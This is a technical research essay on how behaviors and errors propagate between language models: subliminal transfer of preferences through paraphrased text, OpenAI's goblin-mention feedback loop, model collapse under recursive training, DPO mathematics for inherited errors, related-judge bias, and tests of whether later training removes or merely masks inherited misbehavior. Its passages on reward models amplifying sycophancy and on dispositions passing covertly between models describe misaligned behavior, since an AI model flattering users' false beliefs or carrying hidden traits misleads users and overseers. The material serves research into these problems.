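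Prose also seems to transmit behavior more robustly than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as roughly a random network to explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing destroys the signal. But Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found transfer through paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it faithfully reword sentences on unrelated subjects. A student from the same model, trained on these paraphrases, preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the sentences disparaged dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. The preference transferred strongly for only two of five animals, and the study doesn't test the mechanism. Still, it shows that a teacher's wording can affect a student even when someone else supplies the meaning,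 and Tang and Yen's rewriting experiment shows that some of the signal can survive rewording by another model.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of the whole model. Transfer was strongest when these matrices were of medium rank, a measure of their size, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% of the time without one, close to the original model's 8.9%.

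*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the earlier experiments used too little data and the same learning rate for all LoRA ranks. With a suitable learning rate and 250,000 examples, students acquired the preference at every rank. Students trained on all their parameters approached the same level when the data grew toward a million examples. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones. The reply addresses the claim about LoRA but not the effect's dependence on the prompt. That dependence makes the effect easy to miss in a test.

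### Evidence from unaltered teachers

Researchers gave the teachers in these experiments their traits. Ordinary teachers differ in less extreme ways, and the usual control groups provide little information about them. In Gisler and colleagues' study, for example, students of the neutral teacher showed no significant change in preference after training on sentences that disparaged dolphins or eagles. But the teacher and students were the same unaltered model before training, so there was no difference to pass on.

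The closest evidence comes from Tang and Yen's rewriting experiment, which included answers from the unaltered Qwen3-32B. The table gives the change in harm avoidance, in percentage points, after students trained on these answers as rewritten by two ordinary models:

| Student | Rewritten by Ministral-8B | Rewritten by Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −14.5 | +18.6 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.4 | +17.8 |
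| Granite-4.1-8B | +13.1 | +20.9 |

Nobody had altered any of these models, and the rewritten answers were still correct, yet all three students avoided harm more often when Granite did the rewriting. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing the rewriter made a difference of 33 points, more than switching between the two deliberately opposed teachers made without rewriting. Ordinary differences between models may therefore matter as much as deliberate ones.

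The comparison wasn't designed to isolate this effect. Each rewriter made its own mistakes, so the correctness filter could have left somewhat different questions in each dataset. The results also don't establish that students moved toward the rewriter's disposition. Granite's harm avoidance rose by 20.9 points after it trained on answers it had reworded itself, so some of the change must have come from the original teacher, the questions or the training process.

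## Errors that return when a model's outputs train its successors

Developers often train their next model on an existing model's answers, so a habit that one model inherits can pass to the next. If each generation also strengthens the habit a little, a quirk that hardly anyone noticed at first can become common. In 2026, OpenAI documented a harmless case of this kind, in which its models kept mentioning goblins.

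### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

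After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, the company looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of these, "Nerdy", called for a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere.

The company then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs containing either word. That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet as training went on, mentions of the creatures without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The company also searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples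 containing the two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

From these measurements, OpenAI infers a feedback loop. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often. Its answers then enter the SFT data, and training on them strengthens the habit. The evidence is better for the start of this loop than for the end. Creature mentions rose in parallel with and without the prompt, which shows that the habit spread during training, but the reward could have caused this without any reuse of outputs as SFT data. OpenAI reports that the SFT data contained these examples, but not what share of the data they made up or what happened when it trained the same model without them. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy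 personality. But its training began before anyone had found the cause, so the same reward may have caused the increase directly.

An outside test found little sign of the goblin habit in short chats. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post, reports that GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. Ten open-ended questions about fantasy and adventure produced no goblins either. The author leaned slightly toward the view that coding personas bring out the habit, rather than that reinforcement learning instilled it. Both could be true, since a reward can instill a habit that appears mainly in certain contexts. One-word answers are also a poor test for a habit that involves metaphors.

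A controlled experiment would be needed to separate the effect of the SFT examples from that of the reward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes suitable data. Qwen3-4B answered ordinary requests after being given the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin, and only the answers that included one were kept. In one, the model begins with ancient goblin wisdom when a user asks for the time in Perth.

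### Removing the reward, the examples or the words

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. By the company's figures, dropping the Nerdy responses would remove about two thirds of them without any change to the model.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. Without the reward, training no longer favors new mentions of goblins, but the old examples can still teach the habit. With only a filter, the reward would keep producing goblins in every new batch of answers. A filter also needs a list of words, and the frogs show that someone has to check what the list catches. It would miss any other habit that the same reward encouraged, and Tang and Yen's work on correct science answers suggests that ordinary words can carry a disposition too. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained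 with both measures.

These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the instruction forbids talk of goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". An instruction is quick and easy to add, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references. Any answers the model writes without the instruction could still carry the habit into the next training set.

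### A simple recursion

A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows when such a loop levels off. Let $e_t$ be the rate of some error in the answers of generation $t$. A share $s$ of the next training set comes from that model, and the rest has an error rate of $e_0$. Selection and training together multiply the error rate in the model-written part by $a$. Then:

$$e_{t+1}=s\,a\,e_t+(1-s)\,e_0$$

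If $sa$ is below 1, the rate settles where $e_{t+1}=e_t$, which is at:

$$e^*=\frac{(1-s)\,e_0}{1-sa}$$

With $s=0.8$, $a=1.2$ and $e_0=1\%$, the error rate approaches $0.2\%/0.04=5\%$. It rises slowly, because each generation closes only 4% of the remaining gap. A rate that starts at 1% reaches 2.3% after ten generations.

| Share of model-written data | Halved each round ($a=0.5$) | Unchanged ($a=1$) | Amplified ($a=1.2$) |
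|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67% | 1% | 1.25% |
| 80% | 0.33% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.18% | 1% | no limit |

In the last cell, $sa$ is 1.08, so the error rate grows by at least 8% per generation. Starting from 1%, it would pass 100% in the fiftieth generation, which is impossible, so a constant $a$ is realistic only while errors are rare. If each round instead multiplied the odds of an error by 1.2, the rate would settle at about 41% with 90% model-written data and at 4.2% with 80%. Under both assumptions, a modest increase in the share of model-written data raises the error rate substantially when $sa$ is close to 1.

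The value of $a$ depends on the kind of error, so the same loop can remove one kind while preserving another. In the earlier example of a judge that shared the teacher's false beliefs, filtering cut the teacher's own slips from 7.5% of the answers to 0.9%, so $a$ was about 0.11. The shared falsehoods went from 12.5% to 12.8%, so their $a$ was 1.02 before any effect of training.

The closest published relative of this recursion comes from Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*. In their version, every round adds $m$ human-labeled and $k$ model-labeled examples to all the earlier data. They assume that training changes a bias by at most a fixed amount $\delta$, not by a factor, and prove that the bias can never depart from its original level by more than:

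$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is $5\delta$, so a $\delta$ of 2 percentage points can grow to at most 10. The limit exists because humans keep labeling the rest, and without those labels ($m=0$) there would be no limit.

The size of $\delta$ depends on how the model chooses its outputs. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of healthcare workers that don't reveal whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, two thirds of them labeled "nurse". A model that samples its labels keeps that proportion, while a model that always picks the likelier label labels them all "nurse". They saw a similar difference when they repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, with the model writing 80% of the new sentence completions. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model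 sampled its text, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable text. The second increase exceeded the theoretical limit they had calculated from an estimate of $\delta$. Always choosing the most likely output removes random errors, but it can also make a model's most common habit more common when those outputs become training data.

Average scores can hide a growing bias. In an image task where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of pictures the model labeled as dogs rose by 0.8 points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels. Its overall accuracy still improved by 1.6 points because the dataset was growing.

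### Model collapse and accumulating data

Most research on recursive training concerns the broader worry of model collapse, in which models trained on model-written text get steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability, worsened from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

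One cause of model collapse is that a finite sample can miss rare facts. A fact that appears once in 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000. If the next model learns only from that sample, it can't learn the fact or pass it on to its successors. This kind of collapse loses information, whereas the goblin loop added something. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, list the amplification of artifacts from earlier models as a separate phenomenon.

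Their own study asks what happens if developers keep the old data and add each generation's output to it. In linear regression, let $E_1$ be the error of the first model, trained on real data. After $n$ generations the errors are:

$$\text{replacing the data: } nE_1,\qquad \text{accumulating it: } E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1\approx1.64\,E_1$$

The noise from generation $i$ affects only one part in $i$ of the accumulated data, so its contribution to the squared error scales as $1/i^2$. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved much the same way. Their loss on held-out stories rose when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated.

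The proof assumes that each generation's noise is independent and averages zero, which is true of random errors but not of systematic ones. Suppose that every generation after the first adds the same error $c$ to its outputs. By the same argument, the total becomes:

$$c\left(\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

The systematic error reaches $1.9c$ after ten generations and $4.2c$ after a hundred, and it grows without limit. Accumulation greatly slows this growth but doesn't stop it unless fresh human data keep arriving, as in Taori and Hashimoto's model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

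Researchers also disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse even without a systematic error. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the final model can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising.

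Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, consider the worst scenarios for pretraining unrealistic because developers don't discard all their old data, though they take the loss of rare cases seriously. Full replacement is more plausible in instruction data, since one teacher model generated nearly all the answers in the LLM-jp data.

### When a filter chooses what to keep

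Developers rarely train on a model's raw output, so the more relevant question is what a filter does over many rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a model that generates data, a verifier that accepts or rejects each example, and a new model that trains on what the verifier accepted. In linear regression, let $\theta_c$ be the center of what the verifier believes and $\hat\theta^k$ the model after $k$ rounds. For some $\rho$ between 0 and 1:

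$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat\theta^k-\theta_c\rVert^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb E\lVert\hat\theta^0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{sampling noise}$$

If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the noise disappears and the model converges to $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c is the true value. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up.

Training with a biased verifier can improve a model for several rounds before making it worse. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier is centered on 11. A model that starts at 7 and closes a fifth of its distance to the verifier in each round reaches 9.95 after six rounds, but by round twenty it has overshot to 10.95. A developer who tested only the first six rounds would see steady improvement and have no reason to stop.

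Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on those of its own outputs that a verifier rated best. With a good verifier, it came close to a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or began to get worse. They also retrained a small language model on the best eighth of its news summaries in each round. It improved for several rounds and then leveled off, while a version retrained without filtering barely changed. The filter scored summaries against human-written references, so the test provides little evidence about filtering by a judge that shares the model's mistakes.

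Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that biased selection can also remove the protection that accumulating data provides. They model the data as a bell-shaped distribution and keep only the generated examples nearest to a target. Without selection, accumulation preserves most of the original variance, about 98% with 100 examples per round. With selection, the average moves to the target and the variance shrinks toward zero, and after $t$ rounds it is at most proportional to $t^{-\psi}$. If $\psi$ were 0.5, four times as many rounds would halve this bound.

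Even careful selection can reduce variety. Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital that can compare generated records only with those of its own patients, and so discards valid records of patients unlike them. They propose a reference built from several institutions' data without sharing the records, which reduced the loss of variety in their tests. The proof requires selection toward a single ideal, as when a judge ranks answers and keeps the top few. A check that accepts every correct answer, however unusual, would not cause this loss.

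## What preference fine-tuning can change in an inherited error

Preference fine-tuning usually follows SFT, so it is the first stage that could correct errors a student inherited from its teacher. For an idealized version of this training, a short formula gives the exact result and shows which errors the training corrects, leaves alone or makes worse.

### The best model under a penalty

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for that answer. Preference fine-tuning looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes:

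$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes departure from the reference model, using the KL divergence introduced earlier, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into:

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

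$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities $\pi^*$ add up to 1. It doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. The best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by about 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

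Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this result to derive DPO. Solving the formula for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

They also assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels $\log Z(x)$, which would be impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. Let $g(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice:

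$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{g(y_w)}{g(y_l)}\right)$$

### The odds of a wrong answer

For a wrong answer $w$ and a right answer $c$ to the same request, dividing one optimal probability by the other and taking logarithms gives:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(c)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}+\frac{r(w)-r(c)}{\beta}$$

Preference fine-tuning adds the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds of the error relative to the correct answer. If the judge scores both answers equally, the student keeps the odds it inherited between them, whatever the value of $\beta$, though training may still move probability to or from a third answer.

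Suppose the reference model gives the wrong answer with odds of 9 to 1, and a judge prefers the right one 80% of the time. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that the DPO loss on a pair is lowest when the reward gap equals the log-odds that the judge prefers the right answer, here $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln4$. With $\beta=1$, the odds of the error fall from 9 to $9/4$, so the fine-tuned model is still wrong 69% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, they fall to $9/4^{10}$, or about nine in a million.

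| Judge prefers the right answer | Wrong answers, $\beta=1$ | Wrong answers, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 69% | 0.001% |
| 55% | 88% | 55% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 93% | 99.8% |

In the last row, the judge shares the error and prefers the wrong answer 60% of the time, which makes the student worse at either setting. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and amplifies whatever preference the judge has. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$, so in practice a slight but consistent preference can decide the outcome.

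If the judge always prefers the same answer, the ideal reward gap is infinite and the optimum gives the rejected answer zero probability, even with a large $\beta$. The length of training and the other examples then limit the change more than the penalty does.

### Errors that come in many wordings

A student can express the same wrong answer in many ways, and a judge may score some of them much higher than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when a class of answers, such as those that agree with a user's false belief, becomes more common under the optimal model. This happens exactly when the reference model's answers in that class have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than its other answers.

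Preference fine-tuning can raise the error rate even when right answers have a higher average reward than wrong ones. Suppose every right answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of wrong answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually persuasive, have a reward of 3. The average reward is 1 for right answers and only 0.15 for wrong ones. With $\beta=1$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 2.7 for right answers and 2.0 for wrong ones, so an error rate of 90% falls to 87%. With $\beta=0.5$, the averages are 7.4 and 21.1, and the error rate rises to 96%. Weakening the penalty can therefore increase errors that a stronger penalty would have slightly reduced, because the persuasive errors, though initially rare, become most of the model's answers.

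Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or objection to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less often on the others.

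### Random flips and systematic preferences

Random mistakes in preference labels are much less harmful than a consistent preference for the wrong answer. If a random 20% of the labels from the judge who is right 80% of the time are flipped, the right answer still wins 68% of the comparisons. In the example with odds of 9 to 1, the error rate after ideal training would be 81% with $\beta=1$ and 0.5% with $\beta=0.1$. As long as the flip rate is below one half, training still shifts the model toward the right answer, though it needs more data to do so reliably.

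Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for such flips when their rate $\varepsilon$ is known. Their loss combines the ordinary DPO loss with the loss for the reversed label:

$$\hat{\mathcal L}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, reaching the same accuracy as with clean labels takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The researchers tested the correction on a model that continues film reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for positive sentiment. When they flipped 40% of the labels, ordinary DPO ended with an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO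 on clean labels.

The same correction makes a systematic error worse because it treats the minority of correct votes as noise. If the judge prefers the wrong answer 60% of the time on some kind of prompt and the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the corrected estimate of the true preference for the wrong answer is $(0.6-0.2)/(1-0.4)$, or 67%. With $\beta=1$, the error rate in the example would rise from 90% to 94.7%, compared with 93.1% without the correction.

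Newer methods don't need to know the flip rate, but researchers still test them mainly on random flips. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie, and its tests swap 5–30% of the labels at random. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares models trained on flipped labels with a DPO model trained on clean ones. Ordinary DPO won 45.9% of the comparisons with 10% of its labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. The new method, which gives suspicious labels less weight, won 53–55%. It flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the correct ones. Random flips stand out because they contradict the rest of the data, but a judge's false belief produces consistent labels that nothing in the data contradicts.

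*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to modeling systematic error by letting the probability of a flip depend on the prompt and the two responses. It attributes flips to outside causes, such as distraction or tampering, and assumes that the underlying preference is sound, which isn't true of a judge that sincerely prefers a falsehood.

### Judges related to the teacher

Besides the danger that a judge shares the teacher's false beliefs, a related judge may reward the teacher's style. *Preference Leakage* measures how much a judge favors students of a related teacher. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 requests, trained a separate copy of a student model on each teacher's answers, and then used the three teachers as judges. For each pair of judges, they compared the win rate a judge gave its own student with the average of the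 rates both judges gave that student. If a judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the judge's own rate is 20% above it. The leakage score is the average of this relative excess over the two judges.

For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B as the student, the scores were:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
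| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same company and series of models | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero with both student models tested, so the bias isn't universal. Part of the effect may be specific to Gemini, since all the high scores in the main comparison involved that model.

The training method also mattered. When the related models only chose between two responses, and the student learned from their choices through DPO, the score was 5.2% instead of 23.6%. Students evidently pick up fewer of a model's habits from its choices than from its whole answers. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. In a later version of the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when a model rewrote the students'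 answers to neutralize their style.

A judge's preference for style can still prevent preference fine-tuning from correcting a factual error. In the Bradley–Terry model, rewards for correctness and style add together. If correctness alone would make a judge prefer the right answer 80% of the time, and style alone would make it prefer the wrong one 80% of the time, the two cancel out and the student remains as likely to give the wrong answer as it was before fine-tuning. A developer could reduce this effect by choosing a judge unrelated to the teacher, although models from different companies also share many factual errors.

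Judges can pass on preferences that have nothing to do with the answers they rate. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unaltered student wrote number sequences, and a judge told to love a certain animal rated them. The preferred sequence in each pair was the one whose probability under the judge rose most when that instruction was added. After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for the animal was 5.5 points above a control for cats and 9.5 for lions, but only 0.3 for pandas. The effect was weaker and often went in the wrong direction when the judge instead chose between two sequences in response to a written question.

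*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found similar transfer when the student was trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs, using a judge's scores. The transfer appeared in 17 of 48 settings, and the shifts were small. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another model family.

### The right answer has to appear

The formula for the optimum assumes that training covers every possible answer, but a preference dataset contains only a few answers to each request. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss does not directly raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the pairs. Preference data can directly correct an inherited error only if it includes the affected kind of request, a right answer appears among the samples, and the judge recognizes that answer as right.

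If the student gives the right answer with probability $p$, then $k$ samples include it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Probability of the right answer | 4 samples | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Systematic errors are the hardest to correct this way, because SFT on a consistent mistake makes the student unlikely to produce anything else. Suppose a student has learned the Fahrenheit mistake and gets one conversion in a thousand right. With four samples for each of 1,000 conversion requests, as in the LLM-jp recipe, only about four requests would get a right answer. For the others, the judge would compare only wrong answers and might reward the clearest explanation of the wrong method.

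Even when one of the four answers is right, the judge's scores determine whether training uses it. The LLM-jp recipe drops pairs with similar scores, so if the judge scores all four answers about equally, no pair is left and training doesn't correct the error. If the judge makes the same mistake, it may choose the one right answer as the rejected response.

Training a student on one preference pair can also change its other answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a DPO step on a single pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one. Four correct conversions could therefore influence answers to the other 996 requests, but a judge's mistake could spread in the same way.

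### Pairs written by the student itself

Developers can use a fixed set of preference pairs or have the student write new ones as it improves. Kim, Yun and colleagues explain that new pairs can be more useful because the improved student's samples contain more good answers, which makes the judge's comparisons more informative.

Their theory measures this with a coverage factor $C$, which is large when the model that writes the samples rarely varies its answers in the ways that matter for the ideal model. Let $\epsilon$ be the error to be reached in the model's parameters, and $R$ a limit on how far those parameters may move from the reference model. Leaving out constants and minor terms, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case is:

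$$\text{fixed pairs: }\frac{C}{\epsilon^2},\qquad \text{new pairs each round: }\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac R\epsilon\right)$$

With $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is a million comparisons for fixed pairs and about 39,000 for new ones. Both numbers grow with $C$, so the initial model must still produce some useful answers even when new pairs are used. The theory also assumes that the judge has the right preferences. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that with any other judge, the student's preferences converge to the judge's.

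They compared the two approaches on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model as the judge. On AlpacaEval, where a model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the student's score rose from 32.0 to 41.3 with fixed pairs and to 45.4 with three rounds of new ones. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose only from 66.8 to 67.1 with either approach. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, its score rose from 52.5 to 57.2 with fixed pairs and to 55.5 with new ones. Higher AlpacaEval scores thus came with almost no gain in general knowledge, and the approach that scored highest on AlpacaEval wasn't the best at avoiding misconceptions.

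New pairs aren't always better even by the judge's standard. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, trained three models either on their own answers or on answers from an existing dataset, with the same preference model labeling both. The changes in AlpacaEval score were:

| Student | Existing answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
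| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a first round on existing answers | +3.0 | +12.5 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a student first needs varied answers to learn what the judge prefers, and benefits from its own answers only later. The same order makes sense when the student almost always repeats an inherited error. Other models or people could supply the correct answer, and the student's own samples could then reinforce it.

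However, *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) argues that DPO may have difficulty with outside answers when both answers in a pair are very unlike what the student would write, and suggests SFT on good answers first. For an entrenched factual error, that would mean training the student on correct answers before a judge compares any answers.

### When both answers become less likely

Training can also miss the optimum even when the pairs contain the right answer and the judge prefers it. The DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so the loss can fall even as both answers become less probable. Cutting the rejected answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss as much as raising the preferred answer's from 10% to 100%, because both changes increase the ratio tenfold.

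Suppose a student model gives the right answer 10% of the time, wrong answer A 60% of the time and wrong answer B 30% of the time, and the preference data compare only the right answer with A. Training might change these rates to 8%, 6% and 86%. The loss has fallen, because the ratio of right answers to A is eight times what it was, but the student is wrong 92% of the time instead of 90% because B has become much more likely.

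When the preferred response's probability falls, researchers call it likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO made many highly probable responses, both preferred and rejected, much less probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that probability moved to responses outside the training data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. With a modified penalty that grows stronger as a preferred response loses probability, that share was 4.21%.

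One suspected cause of displacement is similarity between the preferred and rejected responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified model, that displacement arises when the model represents the two responses similarly, and reports that it can also damage safety training. Corrections of factual errors often produce such pairs, because a right answer and a wrong one may differ by a single date or dose. Displacement is also especially harmful in these corrections because few responses are correct, so most of the responses that could gain the lost probability are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning.

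More data doesn't always solve the problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which a model with too few parameters, trained on unlimited comparisons, becomes less likely to produce a better answer and more likely to produce a worse one. Whether this happens depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The formula for the optimum doesn't depend on these frequencies, because it assumes that the model can adjust each answer's probability separately.

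Developers often track how many pairs the student ranks correctly during DPO, but a correctly ranked pair can still contain an error the student makes. Like the DPO loss, the usual measure compares each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model. If the student starts out nine times as likely to give the wrong answer as the right one and ends up twice as likely, the pair counts as correctly ranked, even though the student still favors the wrong answer. Developers have to sample the student's answers to find out whether the error is gone.

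## Tests of whether later training removes inherited behavior or hides it

Developers usually judge later training by how rarely the student misbehaves afterwards. That can't separate removal from masking, because it leaves open how a student without the fault would have behaved after the same training. Let $m(c,N)$ be the rate at which a student misbehaves on prompts of kind $c$ after training on $N$ further bad examples. The useful quantity is the difference between a student that inherited the fault and a clean student, when both have had the same later training:

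$$\Delta(c,N)=m_{\text{inherited}}(c,N)-m_{\text{clean}}(c,N)$$

Researchers can measure it in three ways:

1. Compare the two students on ordinary prompts, with $N=0$.
2. Compare them on prompts that resemble the bad training examples in layout or subject. Extra misbehavior here is conditional misalignment.
3. Train both on the same bad examples and compare how quickly each one starts to misbehave.

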